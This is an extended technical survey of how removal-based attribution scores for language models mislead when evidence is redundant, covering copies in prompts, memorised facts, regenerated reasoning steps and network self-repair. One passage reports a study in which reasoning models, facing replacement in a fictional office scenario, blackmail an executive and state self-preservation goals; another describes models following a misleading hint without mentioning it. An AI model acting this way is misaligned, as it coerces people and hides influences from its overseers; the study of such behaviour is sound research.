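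The text model comes closest to the Harlow Bridge example. It kept 76 per cent of its answers with only the gold region masked, 76 per cent with only the copies masked, and 20 per cent with both masked. The separate losses are 24 points each and the combined loss is 80, which leaves a hidden joint effect of 32 points. Unlike in the invented example, the separate losses are above zero, so the text model was sometimes unable to answer from the remaining copy.

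Boxes could also cause failures just by covering part of the page. To test this, the researchers masked random lines with the same total area. This changed between 4 and 10 per cent of answers, far fewer than the full masks did.

The masking failed its validity test for two models. Before running the models, the researchers had decided to treat the masking as valid only if no more than 20 per cent of controls survived it, excluding controls that a model could answer without the document. Qwen2.5-VL and the text model met this standard. InternVL3 narrowly missed it at 20.4 per cent, and GPT-6.1 Sol clearly missed it at 28.4 per cent.

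The researchers read through the surviving controls to find out why. In 8 of InternVL3's 11 cases and 14 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 19, the supposedly unique fact was still in the prompt, for instance in a picture or in a restatement that the text search had missed. These copies make the experiment a less clean measurement, but they don't inflate the main result. An answer that comes from an unmasked copy survives both the gold mask and the full mask, so it isn't counted in the 41 to 56 per cent.

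Sample size is the larger weakness. Each percentage for the copy items is based on only 25 to 32 answers, and the 95 per cent interval for Qwen2.5-VL runs from 37 to 75 per cent. The researchers also chose the facts for this experiment instead of sampling them at random, and made sure the prompt contained a copy. In the part of the data that came from their main sample, the range was similar, at 40 to 55 per cent, but there were only 10 to 14 answers per model. There is good evidence that the effect is large when a copy is present, but much weaker evidence for its exact size. Copies often reach the prompt in practice. For half of the questions with a copy on another page, the top five BM25 results included both the gold page and a copy.

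### Necessity, dependence and source

*One Fact, Many Places* separates three questions that people tend to merge when they read a removal score. For B1 in the Harlow Bridge prompt, they have different answers:

| Question | Test | Answer for B1 |
|---|---|---|
| Is this region necessary? | remove B1 | no |
| Does the answer depend on the fact? | remove B1 and B2 | yes |
| Which copy did the model read? | no removal can settle it | unknown |

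A score of 0 for B1 therefore correctly shows that the model can do without B1 if only that sentence is cut. But we can't infer from this that the model did not use the date in the prompt, or that a citation of B1 must be wrong.

Removing sentences cannot show which copy of the date the model read, however many are removed. One model might take the date from B1 and use B2 only if B1 is missing, another might do the reverse, and a third might always combine the two. All three produce the same eight values of v, and removal scores are calculated only from those values, so the scores are identical. The same problem arises in the case of the two fires if there is no record of which arrived first. Abbas and colleagues make a related point about citations. When evidence is redundant, the drop after a deletion is small, whichever source the claim was based on.

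Some systems act on the mistaken inference. EVICT, for example, masks the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if it stays the same, on the assumption that the model was not using the evidence. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the gold region, EVICT would withhold an estimated 86 per cent of its correct answers when the input contained a copy of the fact, compared with 16 per cent for the controls. EVICT's performance with a model's own citations could not be assessed, because only 18 per cent of the regions that Qwen2.5-VL cited overlapped with the evidence at all.

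Removing many units at random reduces the problem. The researchers ran ContextCite on the text model's prompts, with blocks of text as units and 128 ablations. Some ablations drop one copy and keep another, and others drop them all, so each copy gets part of the credit. When copies were present, the gold block received about a third of its score in the controls (10.1 against 32.8), and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13. Together, all the blocks that stated the fact scored 30.6, nearly as much as a single gold block in the controls. Scores for individual blocks changed considerably between 64 and 128 ablations, so only the averages are reliable. Shapley values also divide credit among copies.

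A reader who sees only the top few blocks could miss the evidence altogether, even though the total credit for the fact is about right.

### Finding the copies first

If the question is whether an answer depends on a fact, the direct solution is to remove every copy together. This requires knowing where the copies are, and benchmarks don't usually list them. The researchers built a detector that works as follows:

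1. Show a model the region under test, along with the question and the answer, and have it write down the fact that the region provides and the key numbers or phrases.
2. Collect other text blocks from pages that contain one of those strings or that rank highly in a keyword search for the fact.
3. Ask the same model whether each block, by itself, establishes the same fact with the same value.
4. Mask the original region and every block that the model accepts.

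They compared this with a simpler rule that masks every block containing a key string. Since the detector masks whole blocks instead of lines, they also repeated the full mask with blocks. These are the percentages of correct answers that survived:

| Mask | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-4B (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gold region only | 86% | 77% | 76% |
| gold region and detected copies | 38% | 35% | 32% |
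| gold region and every block with a key string | 21% | 19% | 8% |
| all known copies | 24% | 23% | 20% |

The detector closed 78 to 79 per cent of the gap between masking the gold region and masking everything known. Masking the same amount of unrelated text did not have this effect. For GPT-6.1 Sol, survival fell from 94 to 69 per cent.

The simpler rule removes too much, although its results in the table look even better. A figure such as 41 per cent can appear several times in a report with unrelated meanings. The rule masked three times as much of the page as the detector did, and only 27 per cent of the extra blocks it masked were real copies, compared with 61 per cent for the detector. It also changed whether the model was right on 9.5 per cent of the controls, compared with 3.3 per cent for the detector. An answer that disappears under such a broad mask may have depended on something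 else in the masked text.

The detector has the opposite weakness of missing copies. Across whole documents, it found only 47 per cent of the pages that the researchers had labelled as containing copies, short of their 70 per cent target. The figure rose to 55 per cent after a reviewer added some pages that the labels had missed. The detector did better in the masking experiment because it had to find only the copies in the six-page prompt. If it misses a copy, the model can still answer from that copy, so an answer that survives masking is still weak evidence that the model did not need the fact.

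Cases with copies can also disappear from the data used to compare attribution methods. DocAttriBench, a benchmark for tracing answers to parts of a page, masks one element at a time and labels as correct the one whose removal makes the answer least predictable. It then discards ambiguous cases. Among 145 questions that researchers could check, the benchmark had kept 68 per cent of those without a copy and 37 per cent of those with one. The gap appeared for every type of evidence, but without the benchmark's filtering records, the researchers could not show that the filter caused it.

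## When the model itself can supply what was removed

A model may have learned a fact in training, so it may still supply the fact after an investigator masks every copy in the prompt. If the deleted text was a step in the model's own reasoning, the model may write the step again. When an investigator switches off part of the network instead of deleting text, later parts can make up for some of the loss. Removing more text does not get rid of these substitutes, because they are not in the text being edited.

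### Facts in the weights

Suppose now that the Harlow Bridge is famous and the model learned its opening year during training. It outputs "1932" whichever of the three sentences are in the prompt, even if none are, so v(S) is 1 for all eight subsets. Single-unit deletion, the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and a linear surrogate all give every sentence a score of 0, because they depend on differences between values of v, which are all 0 here.

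Information stored in the model's weights is a harder problem than copies in the prompt. Averaging over many removals at least divides the credit among copies, but removing parts of the prompt does not remove what the model has memorized.

The model's memory is rarely this complete, and a passage often makes an answer more likely even if the model could have produced it without the passage. But if v(N) − v(∅), the effect of all the documents together, is close to 0, we can infer very little about individual passages from their low scores.

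*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tested the effect of memory by fine-tuning a second version of each of three models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on a collection of passages. The test used 1,987 multiple-choice technical questions, each with six relevant passages, three from that collection and three from a collection held back from training. When the models answered without any passages, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 42.2 to 76.6 per cent and that of Qwen3-8B from 53.8 to 96.8 per cent.

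The researchers compared ContextCite, TokenShapley, Liu and colleagues' fast approximation of single-unit deletion, and TracLLM. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps only the highest-scoring parts. A part's score is its effect when it is the only part present or twice the effect of deleting it, whichever is larger.

Two of the measures concern the unmodified base model. The first is the share of the accuracy gain from the six passages that remains when the prompt contains only the top-ranked ones. The second is the share lost when those top-ranked passages are removed. On Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three passages preserved the whole gain by themselves. Removing them eliminated only 44 per cent of it, so the other three passages could supply more than half.

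Another measure compares each method's ranking of the passages on the base model with its ranking on the fine-tuned version. It gives most weight to the top ranks, and identical rankings score close to 1. Scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33, so the lowest scores are barely above chance.

The paper counts this instability as a failure, on the grounds that a passage that supports an answer still supports it when the model also knows the answer. That is a reasonable demand on a method meant to find evidence. But a removal score measures a passage's effect on a particular model, and fine-tuning changed that effect, so an accurate score should change too. When a model gets 96.8 per cent of the questions right without help, the passages' remaining effects are small and their order may be mostly noise. Fine-tuning on unrelated text might also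 reorder the passages somewhat, so the new knowledge may not explain all the disagreement.

As one would expect, scores from the three methods that use the probability of the response tended to be lower after fine-tuning. TokenShapley's scores, which come from the model's internal representations, changed only slightly.

The researchers also used the scores to guess which passages the fine-tuned model had already learned, assuming that it knew any relevant passage whose removal had little effect. There were equal numbers of learned and held-back passages, so random guessing would be right half the time. The best method was right 52 per cent of the time. The test included only questions that the fine-tuned model, but not the base model, answered correctly with no passages. Because the fine-tuned model already knew the answers, it didn't need the held-back passages either, so there was little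 reason for removal scores to differ between the two kinds.

### Changing a fact instead of removing it

Deletion leaves memory and text in agreement, so the answer looks the same whichever one the model relied on. Abbas and colleagues made them disagree. Their procedure starts with an answer that contains a number or date also found in the retrieved passages:

1. Replace that value with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
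2. Ask the question again.
3. If the model gives the false value, label the answer as coming from the text. If it gives the original value, label it as coming from memory.
4. Discard the case if the model gives neither value or if the result is otherwise unclear.

For example, when the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967. When they dated the founding of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it gave the correct date, 1037, but still cited the altered passages.

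On a set of factual questions, the share of clear cases that came from memory rose from 1.2 per cent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model, and was 15.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. These models are small by current standards, and the researchers did not test whether the share keeps rising in larger ones.

An early version of the procedure changed the passages but not their titles, which could still contain a copy of the true year, as in "2016 Summer Olympics". If a model read the year from the title, the procedure wrongly counted the answer as coming from memory. Correcting this and discarding questions that contained the value lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent.

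The rate also depends on how far the false date is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B it was 4.6 per cent when the dates differed by two to five years and 16.3 per cent when they differed by 120 to 200. A model is more likely to reject an absurd date, so the test partly measures resistance to implausible text. The model's answer when its memory and the passage conflict also doesn't prove how it answered the original prompt, where they agreed. It might normally read the date from the passage and use memory only when the passage looks wrong.

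Some answers clearly draw on both sources. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value, stated the true one and objected that the source seemed mistaken. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the text. When three people labelled a sample of this model's answers, their majority label matched the automatic one 82.8 per cent of the time, and most of the disagreements involved such answers.

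The researchers used these labels to check whether attribution scores reveal where an answer came from. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory above a randomly chosen answer from the text. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Signal | Range over six models | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| change in the model's uncertainty at the disputed value when all passages are removed | 0.70–0.88 | 0.79 |
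| change in the likelihood of the whole sentence when all passages are removed | 0.62–0.75 | 0.70 |
| largest drop when one passage is removed (single-unit deletion) | 0.54–0.67 | 0.61 |
| whether any passage supports the claim | 0.45–0.55 | 0.51 |

The researchers ran ContextCite only on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.507 with 64 ablations per claim. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.413 to 0.605, so this score is not distinguishable from chance. Single-unit deletion scored 0.541 on the same claims.

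According to Abbas and colleagues, the results are weak because deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer at once, whereas swapping a value forces the model to choose between two.

Even the best signal in the table mostly detects whether the model can produce the disputed value from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could do so without any passages for 220 of its claims, yet it followed the altered text for 191 of them. The best signal's AUROC was only 0.65 on the 220 claims, compared with 0.78 on all of that model's claims. So a high v(∅) shows that the model could have answered from memory, but it is poor evidence that the model did.

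Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers to tell from a model's internal states whether it was recalling a name or reading it from a passage. The best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The classifiers also transferred to cases where the prompt contradicted the model's memory. But each training example offered only one source, because the researchers removed a name from the passage if the model knew it and left it in if the model did not. The set-up therefore doesn't establish which source the model used when the passage and its memory agree.

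Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared a model's internal states with and without a document in the prompt. The difference indicated whether the document was likely to have been in the training data, with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.95 across nine models. As they point out, this shows only that the model could have relied on memory, not whether it did so for a particular answer.

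A low score for a passage therefore means only that this model would probably have given this answer without it. The passage may still be relevant, and the model may still have used it. A different model, or the same model before further training, might have answered differently without it.

### Reasoning that the model writes again

With a reasoning model, the units can be steps that the model wrote itself. An investigator can remove a step either by deleting it from the finished text and keeping everything after it, or by cutting the text off just before it and letting the model continue.

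Deleting a reasoning step but keeping the later ones preserves much of what the deleted step contributed, because the model had access to that step when it wrote them. For example, if the deleted sentence calculates a total, the next sentence may repeat that total. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) altered single steps in four ways, including deletion and replacement with filler, and left the other steps unchanged. The outcomes of the four interventions were highly correlated. Models could still recover the correct answer from other steps even when the altered step was important, which the paper attributes to redundancy in the reasoning.

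Letting the model continue avoids this problem but creates another, since the model may simply write the missing sentence again. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, dealt with the most immediate form of this. They studied a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, with an average of 144 sentences, and scored each sentence as follows:

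1. Keep the text up to and including the sentence, and have the model finish the solution 100 times.
2. Keep only the text before the sentence, and have the model finish it another 100 times.
3. From the second group, discard continuations that open with a sentence close in meaning to the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two groups.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

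importance = Σ over answers a of p(a) × log[p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of solutions that end in answer a when a different sentence replaces the original, and q(a) is the share when the original stays. If 90 per cent of solutions give one answer with the original sentence and 60 per cent give it with the replacement, and all other solutions give the same second answer, the importance is about 0.31 with natural logarithms.

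One problem is to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and each of the other four 6s takes four binary digits. For several sentences, the model's reasoning led towards 20, which comes from counting four binary digits for every 6. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of correct final answers rose sharply from that point. An older test, which interrupts the reasoning and prompts the model for an immediate answer, missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the planned calculation.

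Across the problems, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had higher importance than sentences that did calculations. This is partly because, once the model has chosen a calculation, the context largely determines the next line, so the model tends to regenerate much the same line. Step 3 discards those repeats, but for some sentences it leaves fewer than ten continuations, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates then become unreliable.

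The filter also checks only the first new sentence, so the deleted point can return later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured how persistently this happens. They cut a sentence, let the model continue, and searched the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match was close enough, they cut the text again at that sentence and repeated the procedure. The number of rounds before the point stopped returning is its *resilience*. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the point never returned.

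They applied this to a fictional office scenario in which an AI system learns that it is about to be replaced and holds compromising information about the executive responsible. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

All types of sentence looked about equally important under the ordinary measure, but the stricter measure separated them. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, the fewest of any type. Once the point was fully absent, their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For an outcome that otherwise happens half the time, that is a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Planning sentences were harder to eliminate and had larger effects once they were gone.

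The result for self-preservation is the more convincing of the two. To measure the effect of a plan, Macar and colleagues select continuations in which no similar plan appears. A model that never mentions a plan to threaten someone will seldom go on to make the threat, regardless of why it took a different course. Selecting continuations that lack a statement is not quite the same as removing the statement and observing the consequence. If this selection exaggerates effects, the tiny effect of the self-preservation statements is even more striking. Macar and colleagues caution that these statements may still be a poor guide to what goes on inside the model.

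They also tried adding sentences, such as expressions of doubt. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if nothing had been added after 24.5 per cent of handwritten insertions and 11.4 per cent of insertions it had generated itself at that point. In mathematics, the figures were 9.2 per cent for handwritten insertions and 32.3 per cent for generated ones. A model can ignore or overwrite an edit as well as repair a deletion, and how often it does so varies with the task.

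The model's own reasoning can also hide the effect of something in the prompt. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer B. They chose 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then copied the first part of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Anyone who deletes the hint but keeps the reasoning will therefore underestimate the hint's effect, because the reasoning still makes the hinted answer more likely.

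The meaning of a low score for a reasoning step depends on the test. If the later steps stayed in place, they may contain the same result. If the model continued from the cut, it may have made the same point again, and resilience indicates how likely that is. A sentence that the model rarely restores, and whose absence makes no difference, is much more likely to be unimportant. Gathering this evidence takes a lot of computation, since at 100 continuations per sentence, a solution of 144 sentences needs about 14,400.

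### Later parts of the network that compensate

Li and colleagues applied erasure to hidden units as well as words, and researchers now do something similar with much larger components. Each layer of a language model in turn adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the logit, or raw score, of every possible next token. Researchers can therefore measure a component's importance in two ways. Its *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the chosen token's logit, which they can measure during a normal run. Its *total effect* is how much that logit changes when they replace the component's output, for instance with its output on an unrelated prompt, and let the later layers recompute theirs.

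In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts in a model with 7 billion parameters. One would expect it to be at least as large, since losing a component should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, when they disabled the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed much more. Some later layers that normally push the leading answer down also did so less.

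The effect is named after the Hydra, a mythical beast that grew new heads when one was cut off, although the model compensated only partly for what was removed. Dropout trains a network to cope with missing parts, but it did not cause this compensation because the developers had not used it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They define it as

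self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Disabling the head reduces its direct effect to about 0, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the ablation measures only two-fifths of the head's direct effect.

Self-repair occurred in models of several families and sizes, but its amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. It usually compensated only partly for the missing head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

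Some of this repair involves no backup at all. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the running total by a number S that reflects the total's overall size. Disabling a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains gets larger. If no other component responds, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

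If a token has a logit of 15, the same head adds 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, for a total of −0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, although no other part of the network has taken over its function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this scaling may account for around 30 per cent of self-repair. Another part comes from small groups of neurons that normally counteract the head's output and do so less when the head is removed.

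The choice of replacement affects the result here, as it does for text. One test examined a single head in a small model, on the tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. S/S′ was above 1 for 91 per cent of these tokens when the replacement came from other text, and for all of them when it was a vector of zeros. Zeroing a head can therefore produce more of this repair than the researcher expects.

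Larger ablations show how many heads a network can lose before its performance drops. Bogdan and colleagues disabled heads in their reasoning model, which has 1,920 heads. The intact model solved 64.1 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, and disabling 128 heads caused no significant change. Disabling 256 randomly chosen heads reduced accuracy to 52.7 per cent, and disabling 512 reduced it to 37.3 per cent. Testing heads one at a time would have been unlikely to detect what the larger groups contributed to accuracy.

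If two heads are both necessary, as in a logical AND, disabling either one reveals its role. If either head can replace the other, as in a logical OR, finding them requires Mueller's test, which activates a component where it is normally inactive. Most real cases fall between these two because the remaining heads compensate only partly.

This does not by itself make scores for sentences unreliable, because deleting a sentence from the prompt removes its content from every layer and leaves no trace for a later layer to recover. The problem arises when the units are parts of the network. For these components, the direct effect offers some evidence of what was active before the intervention. A head with a low total effect and a large direct effect was contributing in the intact model, and something offset its loss. If both effects are low, the head may be unimportant, or it may work through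 other components that have backups of their own.

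## Why scores shift when inputs repeat each other

Redundancy also makes attribution scores unstable. Two people explaining the same answer can get different scores because a search engine returned an extra copy of a page, someone reworded a sentence, their software drew different random removals, or a developer retrained the model. People describe all four cases as instability, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

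| What changes | What stays the same | Why the scores move |
|---|---|---|
| the prompt gains a copy | the answer | more units share the credit |
| the wording or order of the copies | the fact in the answer | shares magnify tiny differences |
| the random removals | the model and the prompt | the sample is too small |
| the model, after retraining | the training data and the accuracy | the new model relies on a different substitute |

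### Adding a copy

In the two-sentence Harlow Bridge prompt, the Shapley value gives A and B1 1/2 each. Adding B2 leaves the answer unchanged, but there are now six orders in which the sentences can arrive:

| Order | Sentence that completes the answer |
|---|---|
| A, B1, B2 | B1 |
| A, B2, B1 | B2 |
| B1, A, B2 | A |
| B1, B2, A | A |
| B2, A, B1 | A |
| B2, B1, A | A |

A now gets 2/3 and each copy of the date gets 1/6. Together the copies get 1/3, so the date has lost a third of its credit, even though the answer depends on it as much as before. A gained because it completes the answer whenever at least one copy was added before it, which is more likely with two copies than with one. With k copies, A gets k/(k + 1) and the copies share 1/(k + 1).

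Repeating a fact can also raise its share of the credit. Suppose the question is whether lorries may cross a bridge, and the prompt contains the sentences "The bridge is closed to all vehicles" and "The bridge has a weight limit of three tonnes". Either is enough for the answer "no", so whichever is added first gets all the credit, and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the prompt repeats the weight limit, the three sentences get 1/3 each, and the weight limit's total share rises to 2/3. A publisher paid according to these scores could earn more by posting the same page twice.

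None of this violates the Shapley axioms. Symmetry requires equal scores for B1 and B2, but no axiom specifies the total score for two copies of a fact. If the investigator treats B1 and B2 as one unit, the date gets 1/2 again.

The Banzhaf value, which a linear surrogate also returns when every subset counts equally, behaves slightly differently. In the Harlow Bridge prompt, a copy changes the output only if A is present and every other copy is absent, which is true of 1 in 2^k subsets of the other sentences.

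| Copies of the date | Shapley: A | Shapley: each copy | Shapley: all copies | Banzhaf: A | Banzhaf: each copy | Banzhaf: all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

One extra copy leaves the Banzhaf total unchanged, which roughly fits the ContextCite result in *One Fact, Many Places*, where copies split a nearly constant total. Adding more copies lowers the total under both rules. Single-unit deletion is the most abrupt of the three, since the date's score drops from 1 to 0 with the first extra copy and stays there.

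### Shares of very small effects

Now suppose the prompt contains two sentences that each say in full that the Harlow Bridge opened in 1932, and the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.990. Deleting the first sentence lowers this by 0.010, deleting the second lowers it by 0.002, and deleting both lowers it by 0.94.

Dividing each score by the total gives the first sentence 83 per cent and the second 17 per cent, which makes the first look like the clear main source even though the drops differ by only 0.008. If a paraphrase swaps the two drops, the shares swap as well, while the answer is still 1932. Large scores don't have this problem. With drops of 0.50 and 0.40, lowering the first by 0.008 changes its share by less than half a percentage point. With drops of 0.010 and 0.002, the same change takes the first share from 83 to 50 per cent. Moving to the logit scale hardly helps, because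 the shares there are 79 and 21 per cent. Reporting the original drops, along with the drop from deleting both sentences, would at least warn the reader.

Changing the order of two copies can reverse which one scores higher. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, wrote questions about invented places so that a model could not answer from memory. For some of these questions, they gave Mistral-7B two near-duplicate documents followed by eight that did not help. The duplicate that came first consistently scored higher, and swapping the two reversed the result.

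Nematov and colleagues call this position bias, but their example suggests that the scores may be right. The question asks how people greet each other in Blimpton. The model's answer used the wording of whichever document came first, either "touching elbows" or "the elbow-touch greeting". The output score was the log-probability of that exact answer, so the document that supplied the wording would get a higher attribution score, even though either document could have supplied the fact.

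Nematov and colleagues also tested complementary documents, each of which supplies a different part of the answer. The methods identified both documents, but the scores looked much like those for duplicates, with one high and the other slightly lower. They correctly conclude that such scores cannot distinguish the two situations, but the underlying values of v often can. Deleting both duplicates does far more damage than their separate effects suggest, whereas the effects of deleting complementary documents should roughly add up. Their printed example is also a poor test, because the question was what two functions a loom performs, and the model replied only that it "performs two functions".

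Their third kind of question needs two documents in sequence, like A and B1. One document says that Lyra Vael is the most popular actor on a fictional planet, and the other gives her salary. All the methods gave most of the credit to the salary document, whichever came first, and the pattern held on average for three models. The researchers count this as underestimating the document that identifies her as the most popular actor. But the salary document names her and calls her one of the highest earners, so a model might well guess the answer from it alone. In that case, the question did not require both documents, and the lower score for the linking document is accurate.

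### Noise from random removals

Even with the prompt, model and rule fixed, the scores can change between runs because programs usually estimate Shapley values from a random sample. Repeated inputs make those estimates noisier.

Suppose that k copies each contain the full answer. In any order, the copy that arrives first scores 1 and the others score 0. Each copy comes first in 1/k of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/k. An estimate from m random orders is simply the fraction of them in which that copy happened to come first. Its standard error, as a proportion of the true value, is

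√[(1/k) × (1 − 1/k) / m] ÷ (1/k) = √[(k − 1) / m]

With five copies and 25 orders, the standard error is 40 per cent of the true score. Each copy has a true score of 0.20, so estimates of 0.12 or 0.28 would be common. Reducing the error to 10 per cent takes 400 orders. An input that appears only once has no such noise, because it scores 1 in every order. The five copies' scores also add up to 1 in every order, so the noise affects only each copy's share of the credit.

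Linear surrogates have an additional problem, because a straight-line model cannot represent two units that substitute for each other. If either of two units is enough, and all four subsets count equally, the best linear fit gives each unit a weight of 1/2:

| Units present | Output | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 1/4 |
| one of the two | 1 | 3/4 |
| both | 1 | 5/4 |

The variance of the output is 3/16 and the variance of the errors is 1/16, so the surrogate explains two-thirds of the variance. With k substitutes, it explains k/(2^k − 1) of the variance, which is 43 per cent for three and 16 per cent for five. More data cannot remove this error, and in a small sample it acts much like noise.

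Suppose a prompt contains five copies of a sentence and the model needs only one of them. If each sentence stays in the prompt with a probability of one half, as in ContextCite, all five copies are removed together in 1 of every 32 ablations on average. With 32 ablations, there is a 36 per cent chance that this never happens, in which case every output is the same and every score is 0. If it happens once, all the scores depend on that one ablation, and any irrelevant sentence that was also missing from it can look important.

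A poor fit is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the surrogate also explains two-thirds of the variance when two sentences are both necessary, like A and B1. The direction of the errors is more informative because, when both units are present, the surrogate predicts too high a value for substitutes and too low a value for units that depend on each other.

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured sampling noise in BERT classifiers. They ran Kernel SHAP on 500 examples from each of two datasets, Yelp restaurant reviews and MNLI sentence pairs, using five random seeds, which determine the masked texts the program draws. They measured the correlation between token rankings from different seeds, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

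| Masked texts per explanation | Rank correlation, Yelp | Tokens shared by two top fives, Yelp | Rank correlation, MNLI | Tokens shared by two top fives, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 0.52 | 3.2 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 0.76 | 4.1 |

Earlier work had typically used 25, 200 or 2,000 masked texts. With 200, two explanations of the same review shared about one of their top five tokens. With 8,000, they shared nearly four, but each explanation took about two minutes on a data-centre chip. The usual measure of error, the mean squared difference between two sets of scores, did not reveal this instability. With 25 masked texts, it rounded to zero for Yelp even though the two rankings were almost unrelated.

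Stability fell as texts got longer, and it was already poor at about 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that particular words and phrases can strongly affect the label, and that a small sample often misses the combinations that matter. Long reviews also tend to repeat their verdict, which should add the kind of noise that copies produce. The experiment did not separate repetition from length, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

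To solve this, they trained a second BERT model to predict the Shapley values directly from the text, using more reliable estimates as training examples. It took less than 50 milliseconds per text, about 60 times faster than Kernel SHAP with 200 masked texts, and always gave the same scores for the same text. SHAP's partition explainer also avoids random draws, which makes scores more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) found that the partition explainer repeated its scores exactly when the detector was deterministic, whereas LIME did not. The difference between the two methods was smaller when the texts were changed slightly between runs.

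### What averaging gains and costs

Nematov and colleagues provide some evidence against deleting one unit at a time, even though this avoids any noise from averaging over randomly sampled subsets. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions and gave a model ten documents for each, five of them relevant. With so few documents, they could calculate exact Shapley values. They could also search every group of two to five documents to find, for each size, the group whose removal lowered the log-probability of the answer most. The table shows how much of that group each method's top-ranked documents included, with ranges across three small language models and the four group sizes.

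| Method | Model runs | Share of the most damaging group |
|---|---|---|
| Single-unit deletion | 11 | 52–62% |
| Kernel SHAP | 32 | 67–75% |
| ContextCite | 32 | 65–73% |
| Kernel SHAP | 100 | 71–79% |
| ContextCite | 100 | 73–82% |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | 70–80% |

Choosing documents at random would find 20 per cent of a group of two and 50 per cent of a group of five. For groups of five, single-unit deletion found 59 to 61 per cent, only slightly better than chance. Averaging evidently still helped here despite sampling noise, and 100 runs were about as good as all 1,024. But even exact Shapley values missed at least a fifth of the most damaging group. Nematov and colleagues attribute this to dependencies between documents, which a single score per document cannot fully express.

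Averaging, however, showed little benefit in a July 2026 comparison. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate how useful any set of sentences is for answering a question. They used this network to score sentences by Shapley values, averaged over random orders, and by single-unit deletion. On HotpotQA, the Shapley scores ranked a supporting sentence above an irrelevant one 78.4 per cent of the time, compared with 77.9 per cent for deletion. On MS MARCO, both methods scored 77.3 per cent. Deletion ran in roughly half the time.

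In a harder test, with five relevant sentences hidden in a long text, the researchers kept the top 10, 20 or 30 per cent of sentences and recorded how often all five survived. Deletion averaged 68.5 per cent, while Shapley values averaged 65.5 per cent with 50 orders and 68.7 per cent with 500. Deletion has no sampling noise, and Shapley values matched it only with 500 orders.

The two rules gave very different scores in an example with copies. The question asks for the current standard dose of a painkiller and who issued it. Two sentences give the new dose, two name the medical officer who issued it, and one says that the old dose no longer applies:

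| Sentences | Single-unit deletion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| new dose, stated twice | 0 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.8 |
| issuing officer, stated twice | 0 and −0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| old dose no longer applies | 1.2 | 1.3 |
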